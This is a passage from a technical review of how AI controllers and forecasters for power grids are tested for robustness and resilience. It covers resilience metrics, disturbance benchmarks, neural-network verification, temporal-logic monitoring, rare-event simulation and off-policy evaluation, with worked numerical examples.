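Here τ_g is the time part g needs to recover and H is the number of steps in the episode. The cap keeps the sum finite. But in an episode of 100 steps, a district that regains power at step 95 adds 95 and one that stays dark adds 100, although the two outcomes are very different for residents. Zhao and colleagues also use other measures, including the share of scheduled demand that the grid serves. Unlike a reward curve, this share has a plain physical meaning.

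To time a recovery, testers must also decide what counts as a dip. *RESMETRIC* (Koenig, Carwehl and Imrie, 2025) presents software that computes resilience measures from any performance curve scaled from 0 to 1. The software reports the time below a threshold and the lowest level reached, labelled "robustness". It also gives a recovery rate, defined as 1 divided by the length of the dip, and compares the level after the dip with the level before. It can compute the area under the curve too, but Koenig and colleagues warn that this can be the same for a deep, brief dip and a shallow, long one. For example, a loss of 0.4 for five minutes and a loss of 0.04 for fifty minutes both come to 2 score-minutes, although a hospital might be able to keep operating through the shallow loss but not the deep one.

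The software can also combine several of these into a single score. Koenig and colleagues found that in an earlier formula for such a score, the area representing the loss becomes negative if the system performs better after the dip than before it. They correct this by adding 1 to the loss, but acknowledge that the score still contains hidden weights, because one factor can take any value while the others never exceed 1.

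Koenig and colleagues' case study concerns machine-learning models that identify the gas in a pipe while the sensors degrade. A model that was never retrained got worse over time and stayed below 80 percent accuracy throughout. The other three remained above 80 percent until near the end. They then calculated antifragility, which is how much resilience improves from one disruption to the next, and the model that was never retrained scored highest. Its score almost doubled when they switched to another method of detecting dips in performance. With that method, one of the better models had only a single dip, so they could not calculate a trend. A measure of improvement can therefore rank the worst system first, and the result can change with the definition of a dip.

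It is also unclear how much weight the lowest point of performance deserves. KeAi's *New framework to model critical infrastructure resilience* reports a ranking of indicators in which minimum performance distinguished less than indicators of risk and energy autonomy. The paper demonstrates the framework by fitting a recovery curve to data from one water pump after a disturbance on one day, which illustrates the method more than it supports the ranking. For a power grid, minimum performance matters a great deal if customers lose supply when it falls below some level.

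Research outside infrastructure gives some support for measuring recovery at all. In simulated household tasks, *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) found clear differences in recovery between robot systems with similar success rates and safety scores. Similarly, two grid controllers that complete their 28 days would have the same survival time even if one had three long dips and the other had none.

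### A benchmark for forecasts

Many advisors rely on forecasts of demand or renewable output, which a disturbed sensor can spoil. In *Quantifying Robustness*, Windmann, Boschmann and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark to measure how well forecasting models withstand such disturbances. They tested nine types of model on six recorded datasets, including household and business electricity use, transformer temperatures and a small-scale water treatment plant. Each model predicted the next 30 time steps from the previous 90.

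The benchmark applies ten disturbances, mostly to a tenth of the sensors. Some resemble ordinary faults, such as a drifting signal, a sensor stuck at one value or a missing stretch of data. The severity s rises from 0, no disturbance, to 1, the worst that Windmann and colleagues consider realistic. At each severity they divide the original forecasting error by the disturbed one:

relative performance = (original error + ε) / (disturbed error + ε)

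The tiny number ε prevents division by zero. Averaging this ratio over all severities and test samples gives a score R_d for one disturbance. If the ratio falls in a straight line from 1 to 0.6, R_d is 0.8. The overall score is the product over all disturbances:

R = R_1 × R_2 × … × R_10

Multiplying the scores reduces the total to zero if the system fails completely under one disturbance, a failure that an average might hide. Small losses also compound quickly. Ten scores of 0.9 give an overall score of about 0.35, the same as one score of 0.35 and nine perfect scores, though an engineer would treat the two cases very differently.

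| Model | Forecasting error on test data | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| DLinear, a simple linear model | 0.2587 | 0.2754 |
| Transformer | 0.3576 | 0.4745 |
| GRU, a recurrent network | 0.4620 | 0.5948 |
| LSTM, a recurrent network | 0.5016 | 0.6411 |
| Mamba, a state-space model | 0.7177 | 0.5186 |

DLinear had the lowest error of the nine models but also the lowest robustness score, and LSTM had the highest robustness score. Windmann and colleagues suggest that recurrent networks such as LSTM, which process a series step by step, give more weight to recent values and so are less affected by earlier faults. They conclude that a low test error does not guarantee robustness.

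The conclusion is sound, but the ratio probably exaggerates the contrast. Suppose a disturbance raises one model's error from 0.2 to 0.4 and another's from 0.5 to 0.6. The first model scores 0.5 and the second 0.83, even though the first is still more accurate under the disturbance. This seems to have affected the benchmark's results, where Mamba, LSTM and GRU, the three least accurate of the nine models, all ranked among the top four for robustness. Windmann and colleagues describe Mamba's robustness as poor, although its score was the fourth highest.

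The scores also vary widely between datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.34 for LSTM and 0.25 for DLinear, and each average covers only six datasets. Windmann and colleagues call the differences under single disturbances modest by comparison. Someone choosing a forecaster for a grid advisor would do better to look at the error under disturbance in megawatts, on data from that grid. Even that would not show how much the advisor's performance drops, because an error of 50 megawatts is harmless when every line has spare capacity but may be decisive when one line is at ρ = 0.98.

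### One disturbance doesn't stand in for another

Random and learned disturbances had very different effects in the grid study, so it is unclear how many kinds of disturbance a test needs. Li and colleagues provide the broadest evidence, with 82,620 experiments on 18 tasks, including three in voltage control. They disturbed observations in six ways, actions in six ways and the environment in one. Some disturbances affected every controller slightly, and others affected a single controller more strongly.

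Robustness to one kind of disturbance did not ensure robustness to another. Policies that coped with noise on every controller's actions could fail when one controller received false observations. One learning algorithm did better with disturbed actions, and two did better with disturbed observations. Under mild disturbance, tuning a system for better ordinary performance also tended to make it more robust and resilient, but this link weakened as the disturbance grew. A provider therefore can't infer how a system will behave under strong disturbance from good results under mild disturbance.

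In half of the tasks, training settings such as how fast a network learns affected results more than the choice of algorithm did. Changing only such settings raised robustness by an average of about 35 percent and resilience by about 60 percent. A test result therefore applies only to the trained policy that was tested. Another version from the same supplier, trained by the same algorithm with slightly different settings, needs its own test.

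*The Informational Cost of Agency* (2026) times its disturbances in a useful way. Each of its 21 simulated agents, which control moving bodies, runs for 14 undisturbed episodes before a disturbance begins at episode 15 of 50, so each trial contains its own reference period. The eight disturbances have stated sizes, such as 1 or 3 percent noise on observations or a 10 percent increase in gravity, so anyone can repeat the trials. On a grid, other conditions would have to match before and after the disturbance begins, because 14 episodes from calm spring weather would make a poor reference for a disturbance that starts in summer.

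*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) calls for a shared set of tests with rare events, degraded sensors and corrupted data for power systems, robotics, computing and communications. The fields would share a framework for injecting faults, and each would add its own modules. This would make it possible to compare how much risk remains in each field after its safety filters are applied. Such comparisons are difficult because three percent noise on a power line's current is not equivalent to three percent noise on a train's position.

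The AI4REALNET project, whose outputs include the work of Tjhay and colleagues, comes nearest to such a set for infrastructure. Its evaluation framework contains 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*. Each domain has its own simulator (Grid2Op for power, Flatland for trains and BlueSky for aircraft) and its own perturbation agents, which simulate cyberattacks and failures. The indicators cover the operator's workload and trust as well as technical performance, and CORDIS also lists the balance between AI and human as something to assess. AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* organises the work into two validation campaigns.

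This is real progress, since *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) stated that no standard protocol existed for testing such assistants. But with 62 indicators, almost any two systems will each score better on some of them, so the choice between them depends on which indicators count most and what level each must reach. The operator would have to decide both before seeing the results, as with the thresholds in ISO/IEC's draft.

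### From the simulator to the plant

Researchers use simulators partly because real operating data is hard to get. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* notes that confidentiality often prevents the sharing of such data, and recommends realistic synthetic environments instead. The simulator then has to reproduce whatever goes wrong on a real grid, but several of these problems are missing.

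Zhao and colleagues observe that most grid simulators and their interfaces for learning systems do not support large-scale blackouts or a network that has split into separate islands. Since an episode usually ends when the grid collapses, a controller's ability to help restore supply afterwards is not scored, though many people would call this the most important sense of resilience. They extended Grid2Op to cover these cases and started each episode with several lines already out of service. Their controllers learned something in the extended simulator but did not reach an optimal policy.

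Zhao and colleagues describe the observations in Grid2Op as exact, so testers must add any noise themselves and guess what real noise looks like. Independent random errors on each reading are easy to generate, but a failed communications link can freeze every reading from one substation at the same moment. The wrong values would then be consistent with one another, and a controller that has learned to discount a single odd reading might still accept them. If the simulated noise lacks such patterns, a result above 90 percent may be too optimistic, even for ordinary faults.

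The disturbed and undisturbed runs share the simulator's errors, which largely cancel out for small changes in a smooth quantity but may not near a threshold, such as a line's load limit. If a simulator puts every line's loading 3 percent too low, a line shown at 0.98 of its limit would really be at about 1.01. A false reading that delays the controller by ten minutes would do no harm in the simulator, where the line has capacity left, but could put the real line out of service. Before trusting a test with 1 percent noise, an operator should therefore know whether the simulator reproduces recorded line loadings to within 1 percent.

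Recorded data avoid part of this problem. The forecasting benchmark uses measurements from real equipment, so its undisturbed inputs contain whatever irregularities the equipment produced. Recorded data work for forecasting because a forecast does not directly change the demand it predicts, whereas a switching action alters the flows, so records of the operator's actions can't replace a simulator here. Two of the four environments that Li and colleagues call "real-world", for road traffic and voltage, are built from real data, but the response to each action is still calculated.

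Tests inside an operator's own systems could close some of the gap. *AINETUS* (Bessa, 2026), an account of AI4REALNET's software platform, reported in February 2026 that the project had developed and tested the platform's components. The partners planned to integrate them in April on a virtual machine at the French operator RTE, with further releases due up to March 2027. Such a trial can reveal slow responses, missing data and confusing screens. It cannot show how a real grid responds to the controller's actions, because the platform still uses the Grid2Op simulation as its environment.

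## Proved bounds and estimates of rare failure

However many disturbances a simulation test tries, a harmful one may lie between them. Formal verification closes this gap by covering a whole continuous set of inputs at once. The engineer specifies a set X of permitted inputs and a set Y of forbidden outputs, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that

f(x) ∉ Y for every x in X

where f is the trained network. For the grid advisor, X could contain all observations in which a certain line's reading lies between 1.00 and 1.20, and Y could contain the recommendation to do nothing. If the proof succeeds, the advisor recommends some action for every reading in that range, including readings that nobody tried. The action may still be the wrong one, because only "do nothing" is in Y.

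### How a verifier reaches a proof

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes two ways to verify that a network satisfies a property. In the first, the verifier translates the network into constraints and searches for an input in the set X whose output lies in the prohibited set Y. Any such input is a counterexample that engineers can inspect, and if none exists, the property holds. In the second, the verifier calculates bounds on the network's outputs, layer by layer, and the property holds if the bounds exclude Y.

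A toy network with one input ρ and two neurons shows how the bounds work:

h₁ = max(0, 10ρ − 9), h₂ = max(0, 8ρ − 8), m = h₁ − h₂

The advisor recommends switching when m = h₁ − h₂ is positive. For ρ between 1.00 and 1.20, h₁ lies between 1 and 3, and h₂ between 0 and 1.6, so m must lie between 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 and 3 − 0 = 3. Because the lower bound is negative, it doesn't prove that the advisor always recommends switching in this range, although the true range of m is 1.0 to 1.4. The bound is too pessimistic because it uses a low ρ for one neuron and a high ρ for the other, when both receive the same ρ.

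Splitting the range solves this problem. Between 1.00 and 1.10, m is at least 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and between 1.10 and 1.20 it is at least 2 − 1.6 = 0.4. Both bounds are positive, which completes the proof.

Two pieces were enough here, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Each neuron of this type either passes its value on or outputs zero, so 400 neurons allow up to 2⁴⁰⁰ combinations. Marzari and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method avoids such growth in the worst case.

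### Verified networks for power grids

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, applied these methods to a power-system classifier rather than a controller. The classifier labels operating points as safe or unsafe, depending on whether the grid would withstand the loss of a line. For a test grid with 9 buses (connection points), they used a network with three layers of 50 neurons. They also trained a sparse version with 80 percent of its weights set to zero.

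One proof concerns the region around minimum generation and load. The sparse network labels every point as safe up to a distance of 32.7 percent of the input range, but the truly safe region extends only to about 31.7 percent. The verifier therefore proved that the network gives the same answer throughout a region, although that answer is wrong in the outer part of it. Such a proof covers only the network's behaviour, which someone still has to compare with the physics.

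The same proof took 3.3 seconds for the sparse network and more than eight minutes for the dense one. On a 162-bus grid, with four layers of 100 neurons, the solver had returned no result for the dense network after 50 minutes. The sparse network took 560 seconds, and excluding inputs that violate the balance of generation and load cut this to 22 seconds. Specialised verifiers that run on graphics processors have since become much faster, but Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis (2023) found in *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* that these verifiers had to be adapted for power-system problems.

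Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, adapted such a verifier to grids of up to 793 buses. Their networks replace a standard calculation that finds the cheapest generator settings within the grid's limits. The researchers trained one type, which predicts the voltage at every bus, once normally and once with a penalty on the verifier's estimate of the worst violation. The table gives the largest breach of a voltage limit, as a multiple of the nominal voltage. The test figures come from 5,000 load patterns, while the certified figures hold for every pattern with loads between 60 and 100 percent of nominal.

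| Buses | Neurons in each of 3 layers | Ordinary training: test | Ordinary training: certified | With penalty: test | With penalty: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 100 | 0.00 | 3.44 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| 118 | 100 | 0.03 | 1.32 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| 300 | 150 | 0.13 | 2.73 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 793 | 250 | 0.01 | 53.0 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

On the largest grid, the ordinary network looks safer in the test, but the network with the penalty has the better certificate. The certified figures are upper bounds, and they may be loose because the verifier had to stop after 100 or 300 seconds. The true worst breach is between 0.01 and 53 for the ordinary network and between 0.05 and 0.35 for the one with the penalty. The penalty clearly made the network easier to verify, but how much safer it made the network is uncertain, because the bounds may have tightened more than the behaviour improved. Giraud and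 colleagues acknowledge that 0.35 may still be too high for widespread use.

Earlier work suggests that the worst cases lie at the edges of the training range. *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, a 2020 study on grids of up to 300 buses, found the worst predictions there. Its proved bounds on violations were up to ten times larger than the violations conventional methods had found. Training the neural network on a wider range of loads than it will meet in service made the worst predictions less severe.

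### From one decision to a day of operation

Each of these results concerns a single calculation, but a controller's decisions change the grid, which changes its next inputs. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can be robust at every step and still cause a failure as small errors accumulate. To rule this out, the verifier has to analyze the policy and the plant together, so it needs a model of the plant.

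Its bounds also widen over longer time horizons. Suppose the uncertainty in a line's loading starts at ±0.01 and each five-minute step widens the bound by 10 percent. After two hours it is about ±0.10, too wide to prove that a line at 0.95 stays below its limit. According to *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025), researchers often use verifiers that are sound but incomplete because of computing limits, meaning the verifiers never confirm a false property but may fail to confirm a true one.

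For power grids, *Power System CBFs* (2026) reports that bounding all possible trajectories is feasible in models of moderate size. But the studies it reviews verified only grids with passive controllers or no active control. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) uses proofs for small systems and empirical checks for medium-sized ones, and argues that together they make the guarantee for medium-sized systems "almost assured". This may be a reasonable extrapolation, but the guarantee is not proved for medium-sized systems.

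For a switching advisor, a proof for one grid layout doesn't automatically hold for the next. Every switching action changes the layout, and the equations that turn voltages into line currents depend on it. Retraining also invalidates the proof, which applies to one fixed set of weights. The guarantee no longer applies if the real grid differs from the model or an input leaves the set X. The operator can at least check the inputs live, for instance by confirming that every load is between 60 and 100 percent of nominal.

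Some methods trade certainty for speed. On an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark in the survey by Marzari and colleagues, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map every input that leads to an unsafe action. A method based partly on sampling took 0.3 seconds to map about 90 percent of them, with an error of 0.06 percent. Engineers can use such a map to decide where to retrain the policy or hand over to a person, though the unsafe inputs it misses may include the most important ones.

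### Timed requirements as a margin

Operators' requirements usually involve time. For example, a line may be allowed to exceed its limit if it soon comes back within it. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for such requirements. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) describes its use for systems that combine digital parts with a physical environment. The logic can express the result as a signed margin that measures how far the requirement is met (positive) or missed (negative).

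Take six successive loadings of one line:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading ρ | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 1 − ρ | 0.08 | 0.03 | −0.04 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

For the requirement "never above 1", the margin is the lowest value in the bottom row:

min over t of (1 − ρ_t) = −0.04

The requirement fails by 0.04. A more tolerant one is "back to 1 or below within three steps". At each step, it looks at the current reading and the next three, and takes the best value among them. The margin is the worst of these best values:

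min over t of [ max over k = 0, 1, 2, 3 of (1 − ρ_{t+k}) ]

Six readings contain three complete windows. The best values are 0.08 for steps 1 to 4, 0.03 for steps 2 to 5 and 0.05 for steps 3 to 6, so the requirement holds by 0.03.

The margin measures loading, not time. The window that opens with the overload scores 0.05 because the loading eventually drops to 0.95, and it would score the same if the line had stayed above 1 until the last permitted step and then dropped to 0.95. An operator who wants to know how close the recovery came to its deadline also has to record the recovery time.

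The standard language also can't express a limit on total duration, such as the earlier example's 60 minutes of overload per week. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) adds an operator that counts the steps on which a condition holds and compares the count with a threshold. In the series above, the count is two steps, or ten minutes.

### Searching for failures and watching a live line

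Offline, the margin can guide a search for failures, called falsification. Suppose one simulated storm leaves a margin of 0.20 and another leaves 0.04. The search program tries variations of the second storm next because it came closer to a violation, a difference that a pass-or-fail test would not show. Once the margin turns negative, engineers can replay the sequence of events that led to the violation. If the search finds no violation, one may still exist.

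When the monitor runs online, readings arrive one at a time, so it can only give a range for the final margin. After step 2, the margin for "never above 1" can be at most 0.03. At step 3 that maximum drops to −0.04, and no later reading can undo the violation. The recovery requirement is still undecided at step 4, because the window that opened with the overload contains only −0.04 and −0.02. Step 5 adds 0.02, so the monitor can confirm the recovery without waiting for step 6. If the requirement had no deadline and the line only had to return to 1 or below eventually, no finite record could show a violation.

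The margin needs no undisturbed run for comparison, so it is one of the few measures that work both in a simulator and on the live plant. But a negative margin doesn't show whether the advisor or the storm caused the overload. The margin also depends on how accurate the sensors are. According to *A Truly Robust Signal Temporal Logic* (2022), almost all proposed monitoring algorithms assume that the readings equal the true state. For the two requirements above, an error of at most e in each reading changes the margin by at most e. The margin of 0.03 therefore allows for errors of up to 0.03, but not for an error of 0.08, such as a reading of 0.94 on a line that is really at 1.02.

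The monitor can be much simpler than the controller it watches, which makes it easier to analyse. In *Robust Monitoring for Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, Finkbeiner, Keller and colleagues calculate how far a monitor's output can move when its inputs change by a limited amount. In their example, a monitor for an artificial pancreas protects against outliers by discarding glucose readings of 300 or more and reusing the last accepted value. A grid monitor that discarded every loading above 1.5 would have similar protection, but it would also miss a real overload of that size.

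### How many clean episodes are enough?

Neither a search that finds nothing nor a quiet month of monitoring shows how likely a failure is. Estimating that takes repeated runs, and for rare failures it takes a great many. If each episode fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

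p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The grid study by Tjhay and colleagues used 35 episodes. Even if all 35 had ended without a failure, the bound would be 1 − 0.05^(1/35), or about 8.2 percent per episode. To show that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent, a tester needs

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 3,000

clean episodes. At 28 days each, this is about 230 years of simulated operation. The target isn't extravagant, since a rate of 0.1 percent per episode still means one failure about every 77 years.

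A simulator can run faster than real time. If one five-minute step takes a tenth of a second to compute, 3,000 episodes take about four weeks on one processor, which is practical. Showing a failure rate below one in a million would take about 77 years on the same machine. A test plan that allows for one failure needs about 4,700 episodes, rather than 3,000, to support the same claim of 0.1 percent. The formula also assumes that episodes are independent. If 3,000 episodes reuse the same 50 months of recorded weather, they provide only 50 months of evidence about weather.

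### Making failures more common in the simulator

Rare-event simulation reduces the number of runs. One method, importance sampling, changes the probabilities in the simulator so that failures occur more often, and then corrects for the change:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ [ 1 if run i fails, otherwise 0 ] × p(x_i) / q(x_i)

Here x_i stands for the random events in run i, p is their real probability and q is the probability that the tester used instead. Suppose that a severe storm occurs in 1 percent of months, and that the controller fails in 10 percent of stormy months and never otherwise. The true failure rate is then 0.1 percent. In 1,000 ordinary runs, the tester would expect one failure. If the tester puts a storm in half of the runs, about 50 of the 1,000 fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02, so the estimate is 50 × 0.02 / 1,000, which equals the true rate of 0.1 percent.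 In this idealised case, ordinary sampling would need about 50 times as many runs for the same precision.

To use importance sampling, the tester has to know roughly which events cause failures. If the tester adds storms to the runs but the controller also fails on hot, windless days, the runs contain fewer of those days and the estimate for those failures gets worse. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that the method has been used in autonomous driving and aircraft collision avoidance, and proposes an estimator whose error bound holds for a finite number of samples.

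Multilevel splitting leaves the probabilities alone. It divides the path to failure into stages, such as a first overload, the loss of two lines and a collapse:

P(collapse) = P(overload) × P(two lines lost | overload) × P(collapse | two lines lost)

The tester runs 1,000 episodes, saves the state of each one that reaches the first stage, and starts 1,000 new runs from copies of those states. The copies develop differently because later random events differ. If a tenth of the runs reach each next stage, three stages can estimate a probability of 0.1 percent. Six stages can estimate a probability of one in a million with about 6,000 partial runs, whereas ordinary simulation would need about 3 million episodes without a failure to support a bound at that level. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) describes a related technique, subset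 simulation, which also breaks a rare failure into a chain of more frequent events.

Splitting requires a simulator that can save a state and restart from it, and what happens after the restart must be random. If an episode replays fixed weather data and the policy always makes the same decision in the same state, all copies follow the same path and splitting achieves nothing.

*A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) states that efficiency also depends strongly on the levels at which runs split. The signed margin from the previous example could define these levels, for instance at 0.05, 0 and −0.05. However, some failures give no sign in the quantity that defines the levels. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) gives the example of an alarm that breaks after the inspection that would have found the fault, but before the error it should report.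 On a grid, the line loadings could look normal throughout, so splitting on loading would not favour the runs with a broken alarm.

ISO/IEC's draft includes splitting among its statistical methods, but a splitting estimate can be no more accurate than the simulator's probabilities. Suppose that one kind of ice storm hasn't occurred in 20 years of weather records. If years are independent, the formula for clean episodes also applies to the weather and gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14 percent per year. A simulator could assume 1 percent or 10 percent, and either would fit the record. If such storms cause most of the failures, the estimated failure rate is almost ten times higher under the second assumption, and adding runs doesn't reduce the difference. The failure rate given that a storm occurs doesn't depend on the assumed storm frequency, so a tester can report it separately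 and let the operator apply a range of frequencies.

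## Estimates from operating logs and silent running

Operating logs record real weather and the real plant's response to it, so they don't depend on a simulator's assumptions about storms. But they record only the results of actions actually taken, and a new advisor would have recommended others. Off-policy evaluation is a group of statistical methods that use records made under an old policy to estimate how a new one would have performed.

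### Reweighting recorded episodes

The earliest of these methods use importance sampling, as in rare-event simulation, but here the old policy has already determined how often each action occurs, and the analyst can only correct for it. Let μ(a|s) be the probability that the old policy takes action a in state s, and π(a|s) the new policy's probability. Each recorded episode i, with total reward G_i, gets a weight w_i:

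w_i = [π(a₁|s₁) / μ(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π(a_H|s_H) / μ(a_H|s_H)]

estimate = (1/n) × Σ w_i G_i

The weight is the ratio of the two policies' probabilities of making the recorded choices. The probabilities of the weather and the plant's response are the same under both policies and cancel out, so the analyst doesn't need a model of the grid.

Suppose that whenever a line was overloaded, the old policy chose between switching and waiting with probability 0.5 each. Switching earns a reward of 10 and waiting earns 4. The new policy would switch with probability 0.9 and wait with probability 0.1, so records of switching get a weight of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 and records of waiting get 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. With half of the records of each kind, the estimate is

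0.5 × 1.8 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 4 = 9.4

which is what the new policy would earn, since 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4.

For the estimate to be correct on average, the analyst must know the old policy's probabilities, which must depend only on recorded information. The old policy must also have had some chance of taking every action the new one might take, a condition known as coverage.

### How 1,000 episodes shrink to seven

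An estimate that is correct on average can still be far off in any single case. The effective sample size shows how much information remains after weighting:

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

In the example, the mean squared weight of one decision is 0.5 × 1.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 1.64. If an episode contains ten such decisions, their weights multiply, and the mean squared weight is 1.64¹⁰, or about 141. The average weight is 1, so 1,000 recorded episodes provide as much information as about 1,000 / 141, or seven, equally weighted episodes.

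The new policy would switch all ten times in 35 percent of its episodes, but the old policy did so in an average of only one in 1,024. The log therefore contains about one such episode on average, and with a weight of 357 it has to represent more than a third of the new policy's behaviour. There is a 38 percent chance that the log contains none. Episodes with five switches and five waits are far more common in the log, but each has a weight of only 0.006.

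With 288 such decisions, one every five minutes for a day, the mean squared weight would be about 10⁶². However, a decision for which both policies have the same probabilities multiplies the weight by 1. The mean squared weight therefore depends on how often the policies differ and by how much, so an advisor that stays close to current practice is far easier to evaluate.

Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, describe two standard improvements. Step-wise importance sampling weights each reward only by the decisions up to that point, because later ones can't have affected it. For the reward after the third decision, the mean squared weight is 1.64³, or about 4.4, so 1,000 episodes have an effective sample size of about 227. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes, which introduces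 a small bias but keeps the estimate within the range of the recorded rewards.

### Correcting a model with the log

Another approach is to fit a model to the log and calculate the new policy's reward from the model. Such estimates vary little from one log to another, but they may all be wrong in the same direction, and Jiang and Li note that this bias is hard to quantify. Their doubly robust estimator starts with the model's prediction and uses the weighted records to correct it. The calculation runs backwards from the last step of each episode:

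V_t = V̂(s_t) + ρ_t × [ r_t + V_{t+1} − Q̂(s_t, a_t) ]

Here Q̂ is the model's prediction of the total reward from this step on, given the recorded action. V̂ is the average of those predictions over the new policy's choices, and ρ_t is the weight of this one decision. V_{t+1} is the estimate for the rest of the episode. (The formula leaves out the discount on later rewards.)

Suppose the model in the switching example predicts 8 for switching, when the real reward is 10, and correctly predicts 4 for waiting. The model alone gives 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 4 = 7.6. Each record of switching adds a correction of 1.8 × (10 − 8) = 3.6, and each record of waiting adds nothing. Half the records are of switching, so the average correction is 1.8, and the estimate is again 9.4.

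The name refers to the two ways of getting a good estimate. According to *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2016), either an accurate model or knowledge of the old policy's probabilities is enough. The records used for the correction must be separate from those used to fit the model or train the policy. Even with a perfect model, the estimate varies with the weather and other chance events, and the weights can magnify that variation. If the new policy's actions never occur in the log, the correction is zero. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026), a study of software that chooses between tools, warns that the estimate then comes entirely from the model.

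### Lower bounds for a release decision

Before releasing a new advisor, an operator would want to know what performance it will almost certainly reach. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, calculate such lower bounds from importance sampling, with total rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, holds with probability of at least 1 − δ:

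true value ≥ estimate − b × √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

Here b is the largest weighted reward that could occur, which is 357 in the ten-decision example. With 1,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, the formula subtracts 13.8 from an estimate of a quantity that can't exceed 1. A bound in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) uses the mean squared weight instead of the largest possible weight. It would subtract about 1.6, which is still more than the maximum of 1.

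Thomas and colleagues cap every weighted reward at a value c. Capping can only lower the average, so the result remains a valid lower bound:

true value ≥ Ȳ − √( 2s² ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

Ȳ and s² are the mean and variance of the capped values. The analyst must choose c from separate data, and Thomas and colleagues set aside a twentieth of the records for this. They compared four bounds using 100,000 simulated episodes of a standard task in which a car must climb a hill. The importance-sampling estimate was 0.191.

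| Method | 95 percent lower bound |
|---|---|
| Capped rewards | 0.154 |
| Anderson's inequality, which uses the largest observed value | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein inequality, which uses the variance and the largest possible value | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding's inequality | −5,831,000 |

The two negative bounds are valid but useless, since the true value cannot be below zero. They are so low because the largest possible weighted reward was about 2.5 billion, although the largest observed was only about 316.

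A lower bound can also serve as a release test. The algorithm in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, lets the user set a minimum performance and a risk δ. The probability that it returns a policy that performs below that minimum is at most δ.

All these bounds, like the formula for clean episodes, assume that episodes are independent, which is doubtful for infrastructure. *RLOps* (Li, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) describes mobile network data that are strongly correlated over time.

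### How the estimators compare

Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, tested 33 estimators in eight simulated environments. They could calculate the true value of each new policy by running it 10,000 times. No method was consistently best. The most successful, a hybrid of importance sampling and a fitted model, came within 10 percent of the best result in 30.0 percent of cases. Fitted Q evaluation, which learns to predict total reward directly from the log, did so in 23.7 percent, and the best pure importance-sampling method did so in 4.7 percent.

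Doubly robust methods did not always beat the models they were meant to correct, especially over long episodes or when the researchers had to estimate the old policy's probabilities. In one comparison, lengthening the episodes raised the error tenfold, while a comparable increase in the difference between the policies raised it a hundredfold. In the hardest environment, a racing game with 1,000 steps, none of the model-based methods convincingly beat averaging the rewards in the log.

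These experiments predate several newer estimators, but better estimators cannot overcome every difficulty. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (2026) constructs a simulated task in which the old policy's choices depend on earlier events. Even the best possible method needs 43 episodes when each has four steps and 143,982 when each has 24, an increase of about 50 percent per added step. The task is deliberately hard, so these figures are not a forecast for real grids, but grid operators' choices also depend on what happened earlier in the shift.

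With a real log, the true value is unknown, so the analyst can't check which estimator is closest. If an operator has used two policies in turn, the analyst can at least test the estimators by using the first policy's log to predict the second policy's results.

### Why control-room logs are hard cases

Operators are trained to respond to the same situation in the same way. Suppose they handle a certain overload with plan A in 99 percent of cases and plan B in the other 1 percent, and the new advisor always recommends plan B. Only about ten of every 1,000 records of this overload show plan B, and each of those gets a weight of 100. If operators never chose plan B, the log contains no evidence about it. In experiments with single decisions, *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) found that importance-sampling and doubly robust estimates became more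 biased as more of the log came from deterministic choices.

Importance sampling counts outcomes missing from the log as zero, which makes the estimate too low. That is cautious if the analyst measures performance as a positive reward, but it makes the new advisor look safer than it is if the measure is minutes of overload. Analysts should therefore report how many of the new policy's actions the log covers before reporting any estimate.

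Dangerous situations are also rare. Ten years of records might contain 20 outages of a critical line. If operators took the advisor's preferred action in three of them, those three records are the only direct evidence for the cases that matter most. The plant may have changed since the earliest records.
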